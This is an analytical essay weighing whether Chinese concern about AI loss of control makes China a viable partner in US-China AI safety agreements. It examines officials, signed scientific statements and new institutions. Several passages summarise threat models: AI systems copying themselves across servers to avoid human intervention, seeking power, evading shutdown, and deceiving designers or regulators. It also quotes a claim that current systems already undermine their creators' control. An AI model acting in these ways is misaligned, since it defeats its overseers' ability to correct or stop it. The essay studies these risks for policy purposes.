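# Judging the case that China's fear of uncontrollable AI makes it a viable partner on AI risk

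## What the claim says and what would have to be true

The United States and China build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military strength. Some leading scientists in both countries also think it could become very dangerous. They worry partly about loss of control (in Chinese *shikong*, 失控), in which an AI system acts against the wishes of its operators, who cannot correct or stop it. Loss of control is one of two sources of what specialists call catastrophic AI risk, the risk of mass death or lasting damage to civilisation. The other is misuse, such as a terrorist group designing a pathogen with a model's help.

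An AI system that escapes its operators in Shanghai could do damage in Chicago, so neither China nor the United States can remove the danger alone. In American debates, people often treat this as a reason not to act. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes an argument he keeps hearing: the United States must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so the United States can't.

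Some analysts, most of them Western, reject the step about China. In its strongest form, their claim is that Chinese leaders fear losing control of advanced AI enough to give something up to prevent it, and that Washington can therefore make agreements with them that reduce the risk. The introduction to Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast with two staff members of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, puts the inference most simply: China's government and AI community know the risks and are working on them, and international coordination is "therefore quite possible". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns against building superhuman AI, collected Chinese statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), including President Xi Jinping's call that July for measures to "forestall loss of control".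 Some Chinese scholars agree. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University reports that many experts on both sides have similar concerns whatever their politics.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, made an early and more careful version of the claim. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) saw "mounting evidence" that China shared Western concern about extreme risks, and traced that concern from elite computer scientists into Party documents. He concluded only that recognising a common threat was a "prerequisite" for narrow technical engagement, and he thought binding agreements were still unlikely. Enthusiasts who cite the article tend to overlook that a shared concern can be necessary for cooperation without being enough to bring it about.

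The most persistent doubter is Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language. He says that Sheehan, Sheehan's colleague Scott Singer and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark see Chinese and Western views converging, but he argues that the Party's first priority is political control (China Media Project 2025). In a later essay for the project, he advises readers to expect "China first, not safety first" whenever the two conflict.

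### Five premises

The strong claim bundles together several things that could each be false:

1. Leading Chinese AI experts fear loss of control.
2. Decision-makers in the Party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs) share the fear.
3. They rank it high enough to change policy.
4. The US government is in a similar position.
5. Shared fear can produce an agreement that both sides keep.

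The argument works only if all five premises are true, so its probability is found by multiplying the probability of each premise, assuming the ones before it are true. If a reader puts each of these at 80%, the whole argument has about a 33% chance of holding (0.8⁵), so the reader should think the conclusion rather unlikely despite finding every premise quite likely. To be 80% confident in the conclusion, the reader would need to be about 96% confident in each premise.

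This arithmetic can also produce too low an estimate. Each probability should assume that the earlier premises are true, and if Chinese leaders do fear losing control of AI, they are more likely to act on that fear than an estimate made without that assumption would suggest. The 33% is also only the chance that this particular argument works. The chance that China turns out to be a useful partner could be higher, because Beijing might cooperate for other reasons, such as a wish to keep AI-designed weapons away from terrorists.

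Some of the premises are better supported than others. Few people dispute that some eminent Chinese scientists are worried. It is much harder to know what the leadership thinks. Asked in an interview with the China Media Project what top leaders understand about AI, Sheehan replied that "we don't really know" and suggested looking at whom they listen to. Doubts about the American side are common in China. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports the view there that if the United States truly feared frontier AI, it would govern its own companies first instead of racing ahead. President Donald Trump gave these skeptics evidence for their view in September 2026 when he told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

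Shared fear of AI may not lead to agreement. According to an essay from Tsinghua CISS, the university's international security centre, experts at one conference after another identify shared risks and sign declarations, and then fierce competition resumes. The essayist asks why, if the threat is existential, even survival can't unite humanity. One partial answer, from a column in the Jewish World Review, is that Chinese officials already take the risks seriously but suspect that "AI safety" is another name for holding China back. If that is right, more evidence of Chinese fear would do little to support the fifth premise.

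### Four levels of partnership

Much of the disagreement between supporters and doubters is over what "partner" means. A viable partner is a government able and willing to reach and keep an agreement, but some agreements demand much more than others. The table sorts agreements into four levels and assigns the same illustrative probability, 80%, to each premise that a level requires.

| Level | What the two governments do | Premises needed | Chance at 80% each |
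|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | Officials meet on a schedule | An agreement can last | 80% |
| Incident warnings | Each tells the other about serious AI accidents | Chinese leaders share the fear; Washington does too; an agreement can last | 51% |
| Technical exchange | They share methods for testing and safeguarding models | The same, plus worried and competent Chinese experts | 41% |
| Checked limits | They cap or slow AI development and verify each other's compliance | All five | 33% |

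Talks can be useful even if China has almost no fear of uncontrollable AI. Former US officials told the *South China Morning Post* that talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*), and Washington would gain that insight even if no one in the Chinese delegation was sincere. Incident warnings require a little more, because each government has to want to hear about a runaway system. The two governments agreed to both talks and warnings in September 2026, and Brookings' online discussion *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) covered how they were carrying out the agreement.

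Technical exchange requires each side to share something of value. Daniel Castro argues that the United States and China can do joint research, report incidents and test models together without shared laws, according to a summary of his article by ITIF (2025), a Washington technology think tank. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risk for its own sake and the two share what they learn. His test for sharing a technique is whether it adds far more safety than capability. If one made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. He thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably not possible now, and he would walk away if Beijing only wanted to trade safety promises for looser chip export controls.

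Only checked limits require a government to give up something it badly wants, so only they require its fear of uncontrollable AI to rank high among its concerns. Such limits still have advocates, and the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged officials to discuss deliberately slowing the most advanced AI. Because limits demand more than incident warnings do, a person can believe that China is a good partner for warnings and a hopeless one for limits. A good deal of the evidence people offer for cooperation on limits supports only cooperation on warnings.

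### Three readings of Chinese concern

Chinese officials do talk about losing control of AI. There are three main ways to explain why.

On the strong reading, they mean it and would pay a price to prevent it. This is the reading that checked limits require.

On the low-priority reading, the Chinese government is sincerely worried about uncontrollable AI but puts growth, technological self-reliance and political control first. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article co-written by Singer, whom Colville criticizes, comes close to this view. It concludes that the safety of the most advanced systems is "a secondary priority to AI development and economic growth" in China's policy at home and abroad. Sheehan's 2024 article quotes a similar Party saying, that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. A government with these priorities might share warnings and testing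 methods but still refuse to slow AI development.

On the instrumental reading, the talk mainly serves other aims, namely prestige, influence over international rules and relief from chip controls. Colville's best evidence is an official expert commentary on a Chinese AI safety framework. It says the framework helps to "gain international trust" so that Chinese AI can expand abroad. This gives Chinese officials a reason to use the vocabulary of AI safety whether or not they fear uncontrollable AI. It doesn't prove insincerity, since a government can want both safe products and good sales.

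Evidence helps to choose between the two readings if it is more probable on one than on the other. The ratio of those probabilities is called the likelihood ratio. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of advanced AI from a summit in Britain. If the strong reading is true, China might have had a 90% chance of signing. If the instrumental reading is true, the chance was perhaps still 75%, because the declaration imposed no new duties and, as Sheehan points out, Chinese officials feared exclusion from international rule-making. The ratio is 90 ÷ 75, or 1.2, so someone who thought the two readings equally likely should raise the probability of the strong one from 50% to about 55%. If a regulator blocked a leading Chinese company's new model because it had evaded human control in a test, that would be stronger evidence. If such a decision had a 20%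 chance on the strong reading and 2% on the instrumental one, the ratio would be 10, and the same person should go from 50% to about 91%.

The figures are invented, but in real cases too, acts that require a sacrifice move the odds much more than easy statements, which move them very little. Easy statements also add up more slowly than they seem to. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would take a reader from 50% to 86%, but ten officials repeating one approved phrase are much closer to a single piece of evidence.

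### Who speaks for China

How likely a statement is to reflect state policy also depends on who makes it. The Politburo Standing Committee, the small group of leaders around Xi, is at the top of the Party-state and settles the largest questions. The Party's Central Committee meets in plenums and issues decisions that guide policy for years. The ministries, including the powerful planning commission, are under the State Council, China's cabinet. Regulators write and enforce detailed rules. The most important regulator for AI is the Cyberspace Administration of China, and companies must file their models with it before launch. State think tanks, such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) under the industry ministry, draft and advise. Professors at Tsinghua and scientists at state-backed laboratories also draft and advise, but they don't make decisions themselves.

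A call for human control of AI carries more weight when it comes from a more senior source. In 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to always remain under human control, but such a committee commits nobody. Sheehan treats the call as soft law from a single ministry, which did not necessarily represent the leadership's view. In October 2023 Xi put nearly the same words into his Global AI Governance Initiative, and he used them again in Washington in September 2026. Because they came from Xi, they commit the whole system.

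A policy statement's political rank is separate from its legal force. In *AI Policy in China* (2024), Kwan Yee Ng sorts Chinese policy into layers, from binding regulation down to softer measures. A speech by Xi outranks a rule from the Cyberspace Administration, but it doesn't legally bind companies the way the rule does. The best evidence would have both high rank and legal force.

Newspapers and journals need the same care. In February 2026 the state-run *China Daily* published *Superintelligence development*, an interview in which Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences discussed why safety should come first in building superintelligence. An editor's note says the views are not necessarily the paper's, so the interview is evidence about Zeng's views and what editors are allowed to print. *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, ranks far higher. In November 2026 it warned that AI could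 come to threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs reports in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that Sheehan called this the strongest such language in an outlet with that much authority. He adds that some may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

Even a high-ranking speaker's remarks about AI may not be about safety cooperation. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower AI development and tighter chip controls on China, the foreign ministry accused him of "fearmongering". *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found that the official attacks were overwhelmingly about how Amodei had talked about China, though some observers had concluded that China was rejecting cooperation on safety. Much of the country's technical and policy community was sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject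 it, and some influential members privately expressed interest.

Ideas also reach China's leaders from below, so the views of people lower down are worth watching. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that Chinese policy does not all come from Xi's pronouncements. Academics fill the government's advisory bodies, and Sheehan thinks they have a stronger voice in policy than their American peers. Gao Wen, who co-wrote a 2021 paper warning that uncontrolled superhuman AI would end in catastrophe, has led a Politburo study session on AI. His paper is very little evidence of current policy, but it shows that someone with access to the leadership fears uncontrollable AI.

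### What *anquan* means

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". An official who promises AI *anquan* may be talking about runaway systems, hackers, political stability or censorship, and an English translator has to choose between the two words.

Colville shows what the word *anquan* can cover in practice. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration released standards that require developers to test models against at least 2,000 questions, updated at least monthly, and to guard against 31 risks. Some of these risks match international concerns, but the list begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, and a set of sample questions treats talk of Taiwan's democratisation as one such violation. Singer took a safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 as a sign of consensus with Western developers on safeguards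 against catastrophe. Colville replies that ten of the signatories helped develop the standards, so their use of *anquan* probably puts politics first. He has a point about the word, but the text of the pledge supports Singer's reading, because it closely follows the commitments that AI companies from around the world made in Seoul earlier that year.

Context can sometimes settle the meaning of *anquan*. In July 2024, a Central Committee plenum called for oversight systems to ensure AI *anquan*. Sheehan noticed that the clause appears among measures on disasters, food and drug safety, and biosecurity, while a separate section deals with AI-generated content. He inferred that the Party had large-scale threats to the public in mind. An official explainer then made that reading less certain by listing jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations without explicitly mentioning the extreme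 risks that worry Western researchers.

"Control" has a similar problem. Sheehan thinks that Party leaders who spoke for years of "controllable" AI chiefly meant national control over the technology. Puel's 2026 essay in the French journal *Le Grand Continent*, *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, treats China's AI race as inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. Fear of losing control of AI overlaps with fear of the Party losing control, since a system that nobody can shut down threatens the Party along with everyone else. But a system that obeys its users perfectly and helps them to organise against the government raises only the second fear. A text that describes a model evading shutdown or deceiving its testers is therefore much better evidence of fear of *shikong* than a promise of *anquan* or "controllable" AI.

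## Reading the statements that Chinese scientists have signed

The claim that leading Chinese AI experts fear loss of control is the easiest of the five premises to check, because some of them have signed public warnings about it. The most detailed warnings come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University started the series in October 2023 with Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, and two Western computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Yao has won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The first five meetings each ended in a joint statement.

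### From Oxford to London

The first group met near Oxford and warned of "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the announcement from Russell's research centre at Berkeley. They asked governments to register models above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centres and require outside audits of developers. They wanted "clear red lines", with immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, but didn't specify what those lines should be. They also asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Four of the signatories worked in China: Yao, Zhang, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Zhang Hongjiang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI.

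The scientists drew the red lines in Beijing in March 2024. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- have the power to copy or upgrade itself unless people expressly agree and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
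- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The lines on copying, power and deception describe ways a system might escape its operators' control, so they are direct evidence of a fear of *shikong*. Their wording still leaves plenty of room for dispute. "Unduly", "substantially" and "consistently" have no thresholds, and a company doesn't cross the line on self-improvement if its staff approve and assist an AI system's work on its own successor.

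The statement's enforcement plan was bolder than its wording. A country would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that its AI rules met a common standard, and developers would have to prove that their systems were safe. Thirteen people based in China signed, including Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Both were asking for limits on what their own companies could build.

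In Venice that September, the group considered how to tell when a model was close to a red line. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be about to cross a red line. A developer would do only limited testing until its model reached the threshold. It would then have to present a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince other scientists that the design was safe. Governments could forbid further training until independent experts had approved it.

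The Venice signatories also wanted governments to be able to check one another's claims, perhaps through mechanisms built into AI chips. In the longer term, they wanted an international regime to stop anyone from developing models that could cause a global catastrophe. This is a request for checked limits, the most demanding of the four levels of partnership. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, was one of the signatories. The group's funding request had become vaguer. Instead of a third of research budgets, it now asked for safety research funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global AI research spending.

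The signatories at the Shanghai meeting in July 2025 wrote that some current systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", in the text reproduced on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that summer's Shanghai AI conference points out that earlier statements had placed the danger largely in the future. The signatories made familiar demands for testing before release, monitoring afterwards, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. Fifteen people based in China signed, the most at any of the first four meetings, including Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the state think tank CAICT.

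The London statement of April 2026 is mostly about AI-enabled attacks, and mentions loss of control only in its closing paragraph, as one of the "broader set of risks ahead". Its signatories predicted that groups with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year, and that biological misuse was "not far behind". They called for a legal compact with capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release. They thought delay especially important for open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run or alter them and nobody can recall them. That request is awkward for China, where leading developers publish many of their models this way. Both language versions are in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a post by Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang Ya-Qin founded.

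The group may have changed the subject to address the danger it thought closest, so the change doesn't show that anyone's fear of losing control of AI had faded. But the London text is weak evidence about that fear. It is better evidence that Chinese and Western scientists can agree on keeping dangerous tools from terrorists, which is one of Beijing's other possible reasons to cooperate. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang among the signatories.

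The table lists the signatories based in China at the four earlier meetings. It leaves out Chinese researchers working abroad, such as Chen Xin, a doctoral student in Zurich who signed several of the statements.

| Meeting | Signatories based in China | Names that had not appeared before |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | 4 | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang |
| Beijing, 2024 | 13 | Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong, Zhang Peng, Li Hang, Tian Tian, Tian Suning |
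| Venice, 2024 | 12 | He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao, Tang Jie, Yang Chao |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 15 | Xu Wei, Zhu Yibo, Wei Kai, Gao Qiqi, Brian Tse, Fu Jie, Pan Xudong, Hu Naying |

The table counts Zhang Ya-Qin as a Venice signatory, but this entry is uncertain. He helped to convene the meeting, and *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a directory on the website of the research group FAR.AI, marks him as a signatory. However, the Venice list on the IDAIS page omits him.

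### Open letters, a paper and a research agenda

Three open letters are better known than any of the IDAIS statements. In one of them, published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. Zeng Yi signed the letter. The organisers at first let anyone enter any name, and somebody entered Xi Jinping's, which they later removed. This is a good reason to check another source before relying on a Chinese name on a public petition.

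Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng signed it. The statement doesn't mention loss of control or call for any specific action, so a scientist who worried only about AI-designed pathogens could have signed it.

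The October 2025 letter, also from the Future of Life Institute, was much more demanding. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would have no fixed end date and would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng, who all hold senior posts in the field, signed it.

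Co-authoring a paper is a stronger endorsement than signing a letter, because journals expect every author to approve the text and answer for it. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science* in May 2024, had 25 authors, four of whom worked in China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and the political scientist Gao Qiqi. They and their co-authors described how an AI system might win people's trust, acquire resources and copy itself across servers around the world to avoid human intervention. In a passage reproduced in SciTechDaily's *Leading AI Scientists Warn of Unleashing Risks Beyond Human Control*, they saw a real chance that unchecked progress could end in the "marginalization or extinction of humanity". According to Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, they also repeated the Oxford group's recommendation that companies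 and public funders devote at least a third of their budgets to assessing and reducing the risks.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is a research agenda, and Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin sat on the committee that planned it. Its part on risk assessment has a section on how researchers might measure the danger of losing control of AI. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps that section, and its contributors include people from CAICT, Fudan University, Huawei and Ant Group. A person can think a risk deserves study without being afraid of it, so these documents are only slight evidence of fear. They are more useful as evidence about technical exchange, since they show that researchers at large Chinese companies will work with foreigners on a common list of problems.

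### Four questions to ask of a signed text

A reader can judge one of these statements by asking who drafted it, what signing it commits a person to, whether it appeared in Chinese, and whether the same people have signed similar statements before. The answers are more informative than one alarming sentence and the name of the most famous Chinese signatory, which is what enthusiasts often quote. The Venice statement is a good test because its signatories ask for the most.

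**Who drafted it?** The participants agreed the text over three days. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were conveners, so they were not simply endorsing a finished Western document. Other Chinese signatories probably had less influence. Fu Ying, Xue and Zeng joined remotely, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024). Hosts choose the guests and the agenda, and the hosts here were the Safe AI Forum (the non-profit that runs IDAIS) and the Berggruen Institute (an American think tank). A jointly negotiated text shows what all the participants could accept, but it is a poor guide to what any one of them would have written alone.

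Signing a statement does not legally commit a person to anything. The Venice signatories asked governments and developers to act, but neither they nor their employers promised to do anything themselves. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which Yao, Zeng and Brian Tse of Concordia AI also signed, says explicitly that affiliations "do not imply institutional endorsement". Tang Jie's signature is therefore evidence of Tang's own views, and it would be a mistake to report that Zhipu had agreed to safety cases.

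Still, the scientists who signed chose to do so. Tsinghua AIR reported that more than 20 experts attended the Oxford meeting and only some of them signed. The text they signed would let outside experts stop a Chinese company from training its next model, and a researcher who wanted only to look responsible could have signed something blander.

A Tsinghua institute published the full statement in Chinese on its website ten days after the meeting. The translation warns of *shikong* (loss of control), so a reader doesn't have to guess what the signatories meant by *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security. It also keeps the demanding parts, including the chip mechanisms and the international regime, so the signatories weren't telling foreigners one thing and Chinese readers another. The Shanghai statement reached a wider audience. Huanqiu's *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家* (2025), a report on a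 state-media site, told Chinese readers that systems more intelligent than people might escape human control, with catastrophic results.

Small differences between the English and Chinese versions usually deserve less attention. The Oxford statement says in English that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, and in Chinese that it will (将). Loose translation explains this difference, so it doesn't show that the Chinese scientists were more frightened. The London statement was also translated loosely. Its "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" became hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese, and that change isn't evidence about Chinese opinion either.

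Eight of the twelve Venice signatories based in China had already signed in Oxford or Beijing. Someone who returns year after year to sign a more detailed version of the same warning is probably not just being polite to the hosts, so the repeated signatures make the Venice statement better evidence of what those eight believe. They also make it weaker evidence about other scientists in China, since only four of the signatories based there were new.

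### Twenty-five people

The statements from the first four meetings carry 44 signatures from people based in China, but only 25 different people signed. Yao signed all four statements, and so did Zhang Ya-Qin if the FAR.AI directory is right about Venice. Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang signed three each. These six account for 20 of the 44 signatures, and fourteen others signed only once.

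The *Science* paper's Chinese authors are all among the 25, as are the Chinese signatories named above from the three open letters. So are Tang Jie and Brian Tse, who signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 petition. Twenty-five is a minimum, since the public petitions drew many names from many countries, and it leaves out the Singapore contributors, who were not endorsing a warning. But someone who lists ten texts as ten separate signs of Chinese concern is mostly counting the same small group repeatedly.

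Not all of the 25 are AI scientists. Fu is a former diplomat, Xue and Gao study governance, Tian Suning is an investor and Tse runs an organisation that promotes AI safety. The scientists are still an impressive group, including China's most honoured computer scientist, two past chairmen of the Beijing Academy of AI, and senior people from Zhipu and ByteDance. But no one at the first four meetings listed an affiliation with DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent, and Baidu appears only as Zhang Ya-Qin's former employer.

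Signatories meet Nobel laureates and their institutions look responsible, so a sceptic can say they sign for prestige. Yao's own remarks give this view some support. In Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, he attributes the worry about controlling AI that is smarter than humans to "several experts" and praises Shanghai as a future world centre of AI safety governance, which sounds like promotion of the city. But prestige is a poor explanation of his whole record. He helped to found IDAIS, co-wrote the *Science* paper and called for a ban on superintelligence, and he could have gained most of the prestige by doing much less.

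The first premise is therefore close to certain if it means that some of China's most senior AI scientists fear loss of control. If it means that most leading Chinese AI experts do, the statements aren't enough to establish it, because the organisers invited people who were likely to be interested, and scientists who think the fear is silly had no opposing statement to sign. Signatures also don't show how much a person would give up to reduce the risk. Zhipu has kept building more capable models since Zhang Peng and Tang Jie signed, and so has Anthropic since Sam Bowman, one of its researchers, signed in Venice and Shanghai.

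## Checking whether those scientists speak for the Party-state

Andrew Yao and Xue Lan could be deeply afraid of losing control of AI while the officials who set policy hardly think about it. The second premise, that decision-makers share the fear, therefore needs separate evidence. The scientists' warnings support it only if the scientists are repeating what officials think, or if officials are listening to them.

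A Chinese scientist who warns about AI may be a spokesman for the state, an adviser leaders listen to, or an outsider they tolerate. Different evidence points to each role.

| Relation to the state | Evidence that would show it | What the person's warnings reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Spokesman | A mandate to speak for the government; wording that follows official policy and changes when policy does | What the state wants people to hear |
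| Adviser whom leaders hear | A seat on a drafting committee or a briefing to leaders; proposals that later appear in official texts | What leaders have heard and may come to believe |
| Outsider whom leaders tolerate | Freedom to publish and travel, but no trace of the person's ideas in policy | That officials permit the subject |

A scientist can advise China's leaders on one subject and be an outsider on another, so his general standing doesn't show whether they listen to him about losing control of AI.

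### Who has access

Xue Lan has the best-documented access of the well-known signatories. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes him as an important outside adviser to the State Council. He chaired the science ministry's expert committee that called in 2021 for AI to stay under human control. He has also lectured the Politburo, the Party's 24 top officials, three times, most recently on emergency management in 2019, according to an anonymous article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The same article names Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning as the only two experts to have briefed the Politburo on AI, so none of Xue's lectures was about it. Xue clearly advises leaders, but the lectures don't show that he has advised them on *shikong*.

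Andrew Yao has more prestige and fewer known policy posts. He runs Tsinghua's College of AI and a computer science institute whose undergraduate programme supplies founders to leading start-ups. In 2024 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI was like a new species far more powerful than people, and that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". That summer Xi sent him a public letter praising his scientific work. The letter doesn't mean that Xi agrees with him about extinction, but Yao had already signed the Oxford and Beijing statements, and Xi would probably have praised somebody else if he had found them offensive. In July 2025 Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, met Shanghai's Party secretary, who sits on the Politburo. Concordia AI points out that the official account leaves out which risks they discussed.

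Zeng Yi holds several posts close to government. He sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to test Chinese models. He has also briefed the UN Security Council. In November 2025 he and a Cambridge researcher, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, led a report for the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, organises. They proposed international emergency procedures that could suspend dangerous experiments and halt the deployment of models. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* notes that the official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI.

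Zhang Ya-Qin's known access is mostly international. He convenes IDAIS meetings and was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, an evidence survey led by Yoshua Bengio. As a former president of Baidu, he may well have private contacts in government, but on the public evidence he looks more like a tolerated outsider than Xue or Zeng does.

Looking only at the signatories leaves out Zhou Bowen, who signed none of the first four IDAIS statements. He directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and argues that safety should improve as fast as capability, which he calls the "45-degree law". In February 2026 he briefed Premier Li Qiang and other members of the State Council on AI, according to the Chinese government. He also chairs a new working group at TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) reports that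 he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting in March 2026. Chairing the group gives him a way to turn such concerns into technical standards, which Yao, despite his fame, may not have.

### What Zheng Nanning told the Politburo

Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured the Politburo on AI on 25 April 2025. Three months later he spoke at the World AI Conference, where one of his slides dealt with safety. He argued that AI was beginning to improve itself, and that once it ran its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also said that companies and countries that rushed to deploy AI for a temporary advantage would probably weaken human oversight.

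China's leaders may have heard the same warning in Zheng's April lecture, but nobody outside the system knows, because the Party doesn't publish these lectures. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) gives Zheng's lecture two sentences and is otherwise almost entirely about Xi's speech.

Party staff also limit what a lecturer can tell the leaders at a study session. They choose the expert and shape the lecture to fit Xi's priorities, sometimes through as many as three rehearsals. One professor who lectured in 2013 said he needed more than three months to prepare. ChinaTalk concludes that a session usually settles and broadcasts the leader's views and rarely introduces new ones. If Zheng did mention loss of control, Party staff had approved the remark beforehand, so it would be stronger evidence of the leadership's views than a scientist's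 unscripted opinion.

The ChinaTalk writer also sees a clue in Xi's choice of lecturers, Gao and Zheng, who have both spoken about AI's dangers and whom the writer compares to Hinton and Bengio. The dates weaken this argument. Gao lectured in 2018 and published his paper on uncontrolled AI in 2021. Zheng first spoke publicly about the safety of the most advanced AI after his lecture, although he had already warned in general terms that technology could cause disasters. So the Party probably didn't choose either man for his fear of *shikong*.

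The Party leadership chose a reliable insider in Zheng. He had run his university for eleven years and been a delegate to three Party congresses, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025). In July, soon after meeting the Politburo in April, he raised loss of control in a public speech. An insider like him would presumably do that only if he thought the subject was politically safe. The speech is decent evidence that it was, but much weaker evidence of what he told the Politburo.

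### How the scientists got their institute

In February 2025 several of these experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). They presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up to study and test advanced models. MIRI lists it among the signs that China wants to coordinate on AI, but wrongly dates its founding to June 2025, the month Singer and colleagues published their history of it. That history draws on dozens of interviews and credits the experts with most of the initiative.

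Their interest grew after November 2023, when Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. The Central Committee called for AI oversight systems the next month, which some people took as a sign that leaders might support an institute. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then founded institutes and put up websites, apparently hoping to become the national body. Zeng had already announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network", and in September he presented a slide about a national research network at the United Nations. Months went by without an official decision.

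In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, whose ten founding members included Britain, Japan and the European Union. Some Chinese experts attended parts of the meeting, but China was not a member. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) attributes this at least partly to China's lack of an institute at the time. CnAISDA appeared three months after the meeting, on the sidelines of an international AI summit in Paris.

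Its founders avoided choosing a single institution by making it a network of eight existing ones. The members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. One surprising member is an industry ministry research centre that has little connection with AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to promote economic development and balance the members who worry about safety.

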